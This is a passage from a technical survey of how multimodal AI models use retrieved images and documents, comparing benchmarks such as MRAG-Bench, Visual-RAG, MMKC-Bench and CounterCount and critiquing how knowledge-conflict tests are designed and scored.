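| GPT-4o | 68.68 | 74.50 | 5.82 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.87 | 71.10 | 11.23 | 28% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.21 | 62.85 | 5.64 | 13% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.29 | 58.98 | 5.69 | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.35 | 69.99 | 10.64 | 26% |
| Gemma3-12B | 56.84 | 59.42 | 2.58 | 6% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and LLaVA-OneVision had almost the same raw gain, but GPT-4o removed a clearly larger share of its errors. People's raw gain was nearly six times GPT-4o's, while the share of errors they removed was about three times GPT-4o's. That gap is still large, so Hu and colleagues' conclusion still holds, though in a weaker form.

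The usual correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests doesn't change the share, because of how it rescales both scores. But the share is still a net figure, so it doesn't show how many answers the evidence made wrong. It also treats all errors as equally easy to fix. The questions that GPT-4o gets wrong without help are probably harder than the ones people get wrong, since people miss twice as many. Comparing only the questions that both missed would be fairer still.

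In the scenario with unusual angles, people scored 25.16 percent without evidence, about what random guessing would give, and 83.85 percent with gold images. GPT-4o went from 76.09 to 84.47 percent. The final scores are less than a point apart, but people needed the photographs for most of their correct answers, while GPT-4o could have given most of its correct answers without them.

In the scenario with missing parts, the gold image shows the complete object, so the model can compare it with the incomplete one and work out what is missing. The gold image raised people's scores from 58.82 to 83.33 percent, but lowered GPT-4o's from 47.62 to 30.95 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 49.02 to 36.27. Drops this large suggest that the models used the image but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In an average over all nine scenarios, these drops count as a failure to benefit from evidence, although the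 evidence clearly had an effect.

Luo and colleagues' newer scores are for five open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of these when given gold images, still scored below GPT-4o's 2024 result. The newer scores don't show how the strongest current models would do.

### Details that text rarely records

In *Visual-RAG*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2025) designed questions that come without an image and have answers that are hard to find in writing. One question is about the colour of the stamens of the plant *Chamaecrista nictitans*. The colour is the same across the species, but few photographs of the plant show the stamens clearly.

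The researchers started from iNaturalist 2021, a collection with 200 to 300 photographs of each of 10,000 species, and kept species with little description on Wikipedia. OpenAI's o1 model drafted questions about visual features, with instructions to avoid anything in the Wikipedia text. People then filtered and rewrote the questions. A small multimodal model screened out features that appeared in too many photographs, which left about 1,000 questions. Student annotators then marked the "clue" photographs that showed the answer. They kept the 400 questions that had at least one clue but where clues made up less than 20 percent of the photographs.

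Retrieval is difficult even when the search is limited to photographs of the right species. The top result was a clue for 26 percent of the questions, and for 22 percent, none of the top 30 results was a clue.

Wu and colleagues tested each model with no image, with one photograph that showed the answer, and with one photograph of the same species that didn't, to separate reading a photograph from finding it. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people agreed with 94 of the 100 judgments they checked.

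| Model | No image | Clue photograph | Other photograph of the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.21 | 37.65 | 16.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.78 | 18.56 | 6.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.43 | 32.19 | 8.92 |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.04 | 43.19 | 33.27 |
| InternVL2.5 | 26.17 | 38.58 | 31.53 |

The clue photograph seems to have lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 10 points compared with no image, but it raised the score by 21 points compared with another photograph of the same plant. The comparison between photographs is the better test of whether the model used the clue, because the model gets one picture of the right species each time and only the visible detail differs.

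Comparing results with the clue to results with no image mixes the effect of the clue with the effect of having any picture. With a picture in the input, the three proprietary models often declined to answer, which counts as an error. GPT-4o declined to answer 15.8 percent of the questions when it had the clue, which is enough to explain its whole drop. Gemini declined only 7.4 percent but fell by 24 points, so most of its drop must have another cause.

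More pictures helped these models, even when the extra ones did not show the answer. Adding two such photographs of the same species to the clue photograph raised Gemini's score from 18.56 to 45.64 and GPT-4o's from 37.65 to 43.90. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models learn something from the contrast between the photographs. Photographs of the same species helped more than photographs of other species, which fits that explanation. But the models may also have been more willing to answer when they had several pictures.

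The no-image scores are high for questions that text supposedly cannot answer. Some answers are probably easy to guess, since flowers have few common colours, and some may be in the models' training data. Wu and colleagues' search of Wikipedia found the right species' page for 97 percent of the questions, but adding the page's text lowered the scores of all five open models. This suggests that Wikipedia rarely contains the answers, though other websites might.

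Scores have risen since. On a 374-question version, Luo and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.41 with no image, 60.96 with one gold image and 66.84 with five. Adding more images did not always help, as Ovis2.5-9B scored 52.67 with no image, 70.86 with one gold image and 64.71 with three. *VisRet* (2025) adds a harder variant, Visual-RAG-ME, whose questions compare the same visual feature across several entities.

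### Gold pictures, distractors, or both

*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) combines eight existing datasets, including MRAG-Bench and Visual-RAG, and tests models under three conditions: gold evidence only, gold evidence plus distractors, and distractors only. The distractors are items that a similarity search scores as close to the gold evidence.

| Comparison | What changes | What the difference measures |
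|---|---|---|
| Gold only, against gold plus distractors | Lookalikes join the right evidence | The cost of having to pick out the right item |
| Gold plus distractors, against distractors only | The right evidence joins the lookalikes | What the right item adds in a realistic search result |
| Gold only, against distractors only | Lookalikes replace the right evidence | The value of the right content over similar content |

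Adding items also makes the input longer, so a tester who wants to measure only the effect of the items' content has to keep the number of items the same.

The results depend heavily on the dataset. The scores below mostly measure exact matches with the marked answer, which is a stricter standard than the one Wu and colleagues' judge applied. Ji also turned MRAG-Bench's multiple-choice questions into open ones, so the MRAG-Bench scores below are not comparable with the original benchmark's.

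| Dataset | Model | Distractors only | Gold plus distractors | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.9 | 33.8 | 41.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 | 12.7 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Visual-RAG | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.8 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 26.5 |
| MRAG-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.9 | 29.6 | 29.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 | 26.9 | 24.1 | 29.7 |

Models nearly always need the right picture to answer questions about technical plots, because a similar plot contains different numbers. Adding distractors alongside the right plot lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by another 7.6 points. On Visual-RAG, the right photograph raised both models' scores by about 11 or 12 points, and distractors barely lowered them.

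On MRAG-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored slightly higher with only distractors than with only gold images, so Ji's claim that having only distractors severely degrades performance does not hold there. The model may have answered from the query image and ignored the retrieved ones, or some distractors may have shown the right kind of object and been as helpful as the gold images. A no-evidence run on the same questions would help decide between these explanations. If the model scored the same without retrieved images, they probably made little difference.

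### Finding the step that failed

A model may answer a question about a photograph incorrectly because it picked out the wrong object, failed to recognise the right one, or lacked the relevant fact. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) tests these steps separately on 1,149 questions from *CRAG-MM* (2025), a benchmark whose images resemble what smart glasses would capture. In one example, several cars are in view and the question is whether "this" is sold in South America.

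For visual grounding, the model has to draw a box around the object that the question refers to. The answer counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the annotators' box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. For object identification, the model has to name the object, here a Lexus GX 470. To test knowledge retrieval and reasoning, Oh and colleagues remove the picture and put the name in the question, as in "Is the Lexus GX 470 sold in South America?"

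The Qwen2.5-VL models were best at grounding, with up to 67.8 percent correct. GPT-5 was much worse at drawing boxes, but the proprietary models were best at naming the objects. GPT-5 must often have identified the right object without being able to give its coordinates, so a low grounding score does not prove that a model used the wrong part of the image.

GPT-5 still failed to name about 40 percent of the objects. Giving it the name raised its accuracy on the full question from 48.9 to 59.6 percent, which removed 20.9 percent of its errors. Its accuracy with different kinds of help was:

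| Help given to GPT-5 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| Retrieved text | 56.7 |
| Retrieved images | 61.5 |
| Retrieved images and text, after cropping the photograph to the object | 62.2 |
| The object's name | 59.6 |
| The object's name and retrieved text | 73.3 |

Text search works much better when the query includes the name, because "Is this sold in South America?" contains almost nothing to search for. Retrieved images help partly for the same reason, since they come with structured information about what they show. Their 12.6-point gain therefore doesn't come from visual evidence alone. The same images helped Qwen2.5-VL-32B by only one point.

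Oh and colleagues conclude that knowledge retrieval and reasoning are the main bottleneck, since most errors remain even when the model has the name. But they didn't run the model on gold text, so the results don't show whether searching or reading caused GPT-5's remaining errors.

### Similar pictures and useful pictures

All of these tests depend on which pictures the AI model receives, and these are usually chosen by similarity. This can go wrong, as Luo and colleagues' example of the dog with its tongue out showed. In another of their examples, the question is about a car's model, and similarity-based methods rank a picture of a different model first because that car is the same colour as the one in the query image. A photograph of the right model in another colour would be more useful.

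Luo and colleagues' measure of usefulness, information gain, takes too much computation to calculate for every candidate picture. They instead give each picture to a small model, ask whether it would help answer the question, and rank the pictures by how strongly the model favours "True". They prove that, under certain assumptions, this ranking matches the ranking by information gain.

On MRAG-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.35 percent with no retrieved picture. Adding the picture that CLIP, a common similarity-based retriever, ranked first lowered the score to 57.80. Using the first-ranked picture from Luo and colleagues' method instead raised it to 65.56, slightly above the 64.82 the model scored with one human-selected gold image. The difference between 65.56 and 64.82 is only ten questions and could easily be due to chance.

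However, GME, a newer similarity-based retriever, reached 64.38, so similarity is not always such a poor guide, and much of the improvement over CLIP comes from having a better retriever of any kind. The candidate pools always included gold images, which makes the task easier than a real search. *R3G* (2026) also finds that filtering out similar but irrelevant pictures helps, with gains of about 2.7 to 6.0 points over MRAG-Bench's own retrieval for every model it tested.

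### When the gold picture does not help

If a gold picture improves a model's answers more than a similar picture does, the model must have used something in the gold picture. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the gold picture, or tried to use it and failed to make out the detail. In MRAG-Bench, the model may also have recognised the car in both pictures without knowing its name.

Error analyses often don't separate misreading a retrieved image from ignoring it. Ji inspected 50 wrong answers and attributed 40 percent of them to "visual under-utilization", where the model had the right image but misread or ignored it. The two problems need different fixes, because a model that misreads images needs better vision, while one that ignores them needs to give them more weight.

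A tester can check perception separately by showing the model only the gold picture and asking directly about the detail, such as the colour of the stamens. If the model answers this correctly but gets the original question wrong, an inability to perceive the detail is an unlikely explanation. The check isn't perfect, because a direct question also directs the model to the relevant part of the picture.

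The tester could also edit the photograph to turn the yellow stamens red, as with the edited documents in the 200-question example. If the model's answer changes to red, it saw the detail and used it. An unchanged answer would be even harder to interpret than with text, because the model may also have failed to see the change.

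## Planting evidence that contradicts what the model knows

As in the 200-question example, a tester can learn more about where an answer came from by supplying a document that contradicts the model's internal knowledge. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without documents and record the answer.
2. Prepare a document that gives a different answer.
3. Ask the same question with that document in the input.
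4. Mark the new answer as the original one, the planted one, or neither.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of Elon Musk and answers that he was born in 1971. The tester then adds a document with a picture of Musk and the birth year 1974. If the model switches to 1974, the document changed its answer, but if it repeats 1971, that doesn't show that it ignored the document.

### Swapping names in text

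Planting contradictory evidence began in text question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the editing of passages with entity substitution. They took questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the gold passage with a different answer. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, so a model that still answers "Germany" has not followed the passage.

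Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and then calculated a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

For one model, the ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from its own training data and 1.5 percent on questions whose answers never appeared there. This is good evidence that the repeated answers came from training. But the ratio leaves out answers that match neither name. A model that gave 20 original answers, 20 substituted ones and 60 others would still score 50 percent.

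Swapping names can also leave a passage that makes no sense. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", but that doesn't show it failed to read the passage. When Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a coherent false passage from scratch, the models they tested readily accepted it, as long as it was the only evidence. Earlier models' apparent resistance to contradictory evidence may therefore have come partly from clumsy edits.

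### MMKC-Bench

MMKC-Bench applies the method to pictures. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, had a language model list well-known people, buildings, brands and similar subjects. They collected images from Google and descriptions from Wikipedia, and took gestures, emotions and symbols from an existing dataset. A language model then wrote false versions of the descriptions, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 1,573 items of three types:

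- In 757 entity recognition items, the document gives the wrong name for what its picture shows, such as "Eiffel Tower" for the Sydney Opera House.
- In 669 entity knowledge items, the name is right but a fact about the person or brand is wrong, such as Musk's birth year.
- In 147 visual semantic items, the document gives the wrong meaning for something like a gesture, for example "rejection" for an OK sign.

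Each planted document combines a picture with the false text. In the multiple-choice version, the four options are the original answer, two false ones and an unrelated one. Jia and colleagues first record what the model answers without the document. They then report the share of answers that stay the same (the original answer ratio), the share that match the document (the counter answer ratio) and the share that match neither (the irrelevant answer ratio). The three ratios add up to one, so they include the answers that the memorization ratio leaves out.

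Jia, Du and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Pro in a later conference version of the paper. That version lists 1,593 items in total, but its counts for the three types still add up to 1,573. The table shows the original and counter ratios for multiple-choice questions with one planted document.

| Model | All items | Wrong name | Wrong fact | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.71 / 0.21 |
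| InternVL3-8B | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 / 0.27 | 0.78 / 0.11 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.64 / 0.22 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.18 |

Every model kept its original answer more often than it switched to the planted one. Jia and colleagues conclude that multimodal models, unlike text-only models, rely more on internal knowledge than on external evidence. They suggest this is because multimodal models train mostly on single images with captions, and so rarely have to combine sources.

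### Memory or eyesight

The averages support that conclusion better than the separate columns do. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its answer on 81 percent of the items with a wrong name. On those with a wrong fact, it kept its answer only 50 percent of the time and adopted the planted answer almost as often.

A model that answers "Sydney Opera House" does draw on memory, because it must have learned the building's name. But the query image and the picture in the planted document both show the building, so the document contains evidence against its own caption. In one published example, the altered text calls the Eiffel Tower an Australian landmark, which is incoherent in the same way as placing the Washington Monument in London. A model that rejects the planted document may have recognised the building, so the figure of 0.81 reflects both memory and correct perception of the query image, and doesn't measure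 a preference for memory over evidence.

A photograph of Musk, by contrast, can't show whether he was born in 1971 or 1974. The items with wrong facts are therefore the cleaner test of whether a model relies on its internal knowledge or the document, and the models were much closer to evenly split on them. InternVL3-8B was also about evenly split on wrong names, so the difference between the two types doesn't hold for every model.

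Even the near-even split is an average of opposite results. Jia and colleagues break down the wrong facts by kind, again as original and counter ratios:

| Altered fact | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's birth year | 0.04 / 0.96 | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.64 |
| Person's nationality | 0.26 / 0.71 | 0.28 / 0.70 | 0.29 / 0.63 |
| Person's occupation | 0.93 / 0.05 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.11 |
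| Brand's founding year | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.23 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.78 |
| Brand's founder | 0.77 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.82 / 0.07 |
| Brand's main product | 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.93 / 0.07 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always accepted a false birth year and almost never accepted a false occupation. A general preference for one source can't explain both results. Jia and colleagues describe the models' knowledge of dates as fragile. The models may also never have known many of the dates, in which case their first answers were guesses and the document contradicted little. Plausibility probably matters too. A birth year that is off by three years doesn't look suspicious, but a false occupation for a famous footballer does, especially if the photograph shows him in his kit.

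A second task in MMKC-Bench helps distinguish rejecting a document from overlooking it. The model receives a document and must judge whether it contains a conflict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 87 percent of the wrong names and raised a false alarm on only 8 percent of the unaltered documents. If these were the same items as in the first task, it both detected the wrong name and kept its own answer on at least 68 percent of them, which looks like rejection. It detected only 51 percent of the wrong facts. InternVL3-8B detected 44 percent of the wrong names, which fits its greater tendency to adopt them. However, asking about conflicts may prompt a model to check for them, so it may detect fewer when it is only answering the question.

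### When a model ought to follow a document

In MMKC-Bench the planted document is always false. Every original answer is a failure if the model is supposed to report what its documents state, but most are successes if it is supposed to give true answers. Longpre and colleagues faced the same problem when they replaced names with things of the wrong kind, as in a passage where the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. They generally wanted models to follow the passage, but accepted that in such cases a model "may have good reason to doubt" it.

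A rough calculation shows when following the document makes sense. Suppose documents of some kind are right with probability d and the model's memory is right with probability m, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right about the current question. Then

probability that the document is right = d(1 − m) / [ d(1 − m) + m(1 − d) ]

When a document and the model's memory disagree and exactly one of them is right, the model should follow whichever source is more reliable for that kind of question. If documents are right 95 percent of the time and the model remembers birth years correctly 80 percent of the time, the document is right in 83 percent of these disagreements. If the model names famous landmarks correctly 99 percent of the time, the document is right in only 16 percent. A model that accepts new birth years but rejects new names for the Sydney Opera House could therefore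 be behaving sensibly, even though it gets the birth years in MMKC-Bench wrong.

A test in which every document is false can't distinguish this policy from ignoring documents altogether, because a model that ignores them would still correctly answer every question it already knows the answer to. *ClashEval* (2024), a text-only benchmark, avoids this problem by including both true and false documents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the right answer.

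| Model | Memory right, document wrong | Memory wrong, document right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed correct documents equally often, but Claude Opus rejected far more of the false ones. A score that counted only how often a model follows its documents would rank GPT-4o higher.

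Real search results can also both help and mislead a model. In *CC-VQA*, Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 questions about photographs from the InfoSeek benchmark, with and without retrieved articles. Retrieval brought a 16.82 percent gain in accuracy, but it also introduced errors on 10.53 percent of the questions the model had answered correctly without it. Hong and colleagues attribute these errors to knowledge conflicts. Some may not involve a conflict, since an article about the wrong species, for example, can mislead a model that had no firm knowledge of the answer.

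### Telling the model which source to follow

Another way around the problem is to tell the model which source to use, so that each question has one right answer. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 altered or unusual images. One image shows the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. The model has to say what surrounds the tower, once when told to consider only the image (the right answer is "desert") and once when told to ignore it ("cityscape"). An item counts as correct only if the model gets both right. In the main scoring, this means giving the right answer a higher probability than the other one each time.

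Under this paired score, a model that always describes the picture, or always gives the usual answer, gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25 percent of the pairs. The six small open models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 14.7 percent.

The result is below chance because the models favoured the same answer under both instructions on roughly 85 percent of the items. When the two instructions are scored separately, the models followed the image when told to on 45.7 percent of the items and ignored it when told to on 68.9 percent. Subtracting the pairs they got right from each score shows that they gave the image's answer under both instructions on 31.0 percent of the items and the usual answer under both on 54.2 percent. They did the opposite of each instruction on only about 0.1 percent.

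The models leaned towards the image on questions about colour and size, and towards the usual answer on questions about surroundings, counts and weights. They got 32.8 percent of the colour pairs right, but only 2.8 percent of the counting pairs and 0.5 percent of the weight pairs. The weight questions show two objects on a balance, so the model has to infer which is heavier rather than read it directly from the picture. When a sentence stated the same content as the image, the average across all question types rose to 43.4 percent.

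Li and colleagues also tested whether the models had detected the altered detail at all. They trained a second network, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw a picture from the numbers that represent it in a model's last layer. When they gave this network the numbers for pictures of altered animals, between 93 and 98 percent of the redrawn pictures had the altered number of legs. The three models in this test almost never counted the legs correctly. A failure to detect the detail is therefore unlikely to explain the wrong counts, at least for large, simple features like these. The test is not conclusive, because a network trained for the purpose may extract information that the model itself can't use when it answers.

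Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples about surroundings and similar properties raised the models' score to 52.7 percent of pairs and improved their answers to types of question they had not trained on. Li and colleagues also found a single direction in each model's internal activity that controls how much it relies on the image or on memory. Pushing the activity along that direction, with no instruction in the prompt, gave a score of 37.7 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for a random direction. The models could evidently answer from either source on many more items than they did at first.

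WhatIfVis measures control, which is useful when a system's designer knows which source to trust. It doesn't show what a model does when nobody tells it which one to follow. A low score can also reflect generally poor instruction-following, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

### A rabbit with four ears

Questions about the picture itself avoid the problem more simply, because the correct answer depends on what the picture shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of images made with an image generator. One image in each pair is ordinary, and the other shows something with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The question is always how many of that part there are.

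The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 percent on the ordinary images to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. The human scores are based on majority votes among 25 people, so they somewhat overstate how accurate one person would be, but the altered images are clearly not hard to read.

The wrong answers are more informative than the fall in accuracy, because 77 percent of them were the usual count. On the altered images, the models gave the usual count 39.1 percent of the time and some other wrong count 11.4 percent of the time. With three wrong options, random errors would match the usual count about a third of the time. Difficulty with counting contributed to the errors, since accuracy also fell as the number of parts grew, but it can't easily explain why so many of them were the usual count.

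Recent models have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, with 96.9 percent, but only 47.5 percent on the altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B reached 64.6 percent. The average rose by 4.3 points when the prompt warned that some images were altered and told the models to count only what was visible. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised their average by 3.8 points. The models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. When the edit removed something, such as one of a dog's legs, they gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time.

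*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on PriVE-Bench, which pairs original and altered images covering missing objects, counts, fashion logos, everyday products and brain scans. GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on the original images and 46.7 percent on the altered ones. On the altered images, 51.3 percent of its answers matched the usual expectation instead of the image, and 2.0 percent were wrong in some other way. These figures probably overstate how often this happens in everyday use, because the prompts deliberately mention the usual expectation before the question.

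Sun and colleagues then supplied more visual evidence. An enlarged view of the altered part raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and a cropped view raised GPT-5's by 4.5. For the six open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points, so showing a model the relevant part of an image does not ensure that the model uses it.

In WhatIfVis, CounterCount and PriVE-Bench, the tester gives the model the picture that the question is about, so the model doesn't work with search results. In a retrieval system, the model would also have to decide whether a retrieved picture shows the same thing as the query image and whether its source is reliable. A model that miscounts the ears in a picture it was asked about will probably miscount them in a retrieved one. Success on these benchmarks is a less reliable predictor of success with retrieval, because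 a retrieved photograph of a four-eared rabbit is weak evidence of how many ears the user's rabbit has.

### Controls for a sound test

The tester first has to confirm that the model knows the original answer. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that an altered document may not conflict with anything if the model didn't know the answer. MMKC-Bench treats any answer the model gives without the document as its internal knowledge, whether that answer is right, wrong or a guess. Xie and colleagues use a stricter test, in which they ask the model for background information along with its answer, then give that background back to it as evidence and ask again. In one set of questions, between 2.3 and 16.6 percent of answers changed, depending on the model, and they discarded the questions where this happened. With a photograph, the tester also needs to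 check that the model recognises the subject. If it can't identify Musk, an altered birth year doesn't contradict anything it knows about the person in the photograph.

The alteration should be plausible, and the rest of the document should fit it. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, human graders judged 84 percent of same-category substitutions grammatical, compared with 98 percent of the original answers. In a multimodal document, the picture must also fit the alteration, which rules out most false names for famous buildings. The format of the planted evidence can also affect the result. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) and *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) investigate this by comparing text with images.

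Multiple-choice questions need an open-ended version alongside them. A list of options shows the model its original answer again, next to the planted one, and this can change which it gives. On the wrong facts in MMKC-Bench, the original and counter ratios were:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.62 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.53 |
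| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.46 / 0.35 |

Without the options, three of the four models gave the planted answer more often than their own. Jia and colleagues write that the overall trends are the same in both formats, which is true of the averages over all items. But on the items that best test memory against a document, most of the models no longer favor internal knowledge when the options are removed. More of the open-ended answers also match neither source, and some of those may be right answers in unexpected words.

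Finally, the tester should also run each question with the unaltered document, because altering a document can disrupt an answer for reasons unrelated to the conflict. Longpre and colleagues did something close to this by replacing names with equivalent ones, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The passage was still true, yet at least 15 percent of the model's answers matched neither name. Some were other forms of the right name, which the strict marking rejected, but others were real errors.

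With three runs per question, the patterns are easier to interpret. In the Musk example, the true document gives 1971 and the altered one 1974:

| No document | True document | Altered document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1971 | 1974 | The document overrode the model's own answer |
| 1971 | 1971 | 1971 | The model rejected the false document or never used either one |
| 1968 | 1971 | 1974 | The model used both documents, with no correct knowledge to override |
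| 1968 | 1968 | 1968 | The model failed to use either document |

The last row is stronger evidence of neglect than the second, because the model kept a wrong answer even when a document gave the right one.

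## The same evidence as text or as a picture

Some tests present the same content in different forms, whereas tests with planted evidence change what a document states. A retrieval system may supply a web page as text or as a screenshot, and a user may name a building or upload a photograph of it. If changing only the form changes the answer, the model's use of evidence depends on form as well as content.

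### A passage and a picture of the passage

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* gives models passages that contradict their internal knowledge, each either as ordinary text or as an image of the same words in black on white. The passages come from NQ-SWAP, which contains Longpre and colleagues' swapped names, and ConflictQA, which contains coherent passages like those Xie and colleagues had a language model write.

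The researchers asked 13 models each question five times without evidence and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. They then supplied a passage that contradicted this answer, so a model that was wrong received a true passage. A model counted as following the passage only if all three of its new answers matched it. The gap between the two forms is

gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate),

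where each rate is the share of questions on which the model followed the passage in that form.

On each collection, nine of the 13 models followed passages more often as images than as text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, 42.86 on ConflictQA. Combined with the raw difference of 32 points, this implies that it followed about 53 percent of the passages as images and 21 percent as text. Most open models had small gaps, partly because they followed the passages so often in both forms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, followed about 82 percent as text and 89 percent as images. Two LLaVA models followed text more often, and GPT-4o followed images more often on ConflictQA but text more often on NQ-SWAP.

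In a second test, each model received two false passages with different answers, one as text and one as an image. The researchers also swapped which passage had which form, so that a more convincing passage couldn't produce the gap. These are some of the results on ConflictQA:

| Model | One passage | Image first, then text | Text first, then image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.86 | 79.41 | 84.62 |
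| GPT-5.4 | 15.29 | 1.80 | 63.37 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.64 | −38.24 | 79.25 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 | −93.03 | 58.77 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.34 | −81.64 | −85.65 |

Most of the open models followed whichever passage came last. Reversing the order switched the preferred form for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP. Qwen3-Omni would appear to prefer text on a benchmark that always put the image first, and images on one that always put the image last. Position alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the gaps were never much above 20 in either direction when both passages had the same form.

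Telling the models to consider both sources did not reliably help. With the image first, this instruction brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B closer to balance, but it raised GPT-5.4's gap from 1.80 to 71.26.

### Why the form could matter

Part of the cause may be how a model prepares an image before its main network processes it. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL images cut and resized in LLaVA's way, its gap on NQ-SWAP went from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. The reverse change moved LLaVA's gap only to −30.91, so preparation can't be the whole explanation. Resizing may also have made the words harder to read, in which case Qwen2.5-VL's gap changed because it got less information from the image, not because it gave the image less weight.

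van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, control for legibility. They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image, and as a mixture of both, and kept only the questions that a model could transcribe perfectly from the image. The share of questions with the same answer in all three forms still ranged from 6.6 percent for the smallest DeepSeek-VL2 model to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. Misreading therefore can't explain all of the difference between forms.

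Nearly all of these models were more accurate with text. This is compatible with the preference for images in the first test because the two tests measure different things. Van Sprang and colleagues asked models to solve exam questions and equations, while *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* measured how often a passage overrode an answer the model already had. A model can reason less well from an image than from text and still be more likely to adopt an answer from it.

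The form of a passage can also make it stand out. In a test with 170 search questions, *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* placed the gold passage among nine text distractors. Showing the gold passage as an image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ROUGE-L score by 6.59 points when the passage was in the middle. The researchers suggest using images to direct a model's attention to relevant passages. However, the gold passage was the only image, so its form revealed which document mattered. A fairer test would sometimes show a distractor as the image instead.

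### A subject named in text or shown in a picture

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* keeps the contradicting document as text and changes how the question identifies its subject. For example, the document might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The question asks where the tower is, and either names it or shows a photograph of it.

The researchers started with 37,970 pairs, each made up of a subject (a celebrity, building or artwork) and a false statement about it. For each model, they kept only the pairs where it recognised the subject in the picture and knew the true fact whether the subject was named or shown, so a failure to recognise the subject can't easily explain the results. This left between 1,088 and 2,600 pairs per model. The table shows how often models gave the answer from memory instead of the one in the document.

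| Model | Question | Subject named (%) | Subject shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Country of a building | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of an artwork | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Artist of an artwork | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of an artwork | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Birth year of a celebrity | 2.1 | 2.1 |

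The effect is very large for some models and questions and absent for others. It tends to be largest for facts closely tied to a subject's identity, such as who painted a picture. There is almost no effect for birth years because the models accepted the document's year nearly every time.

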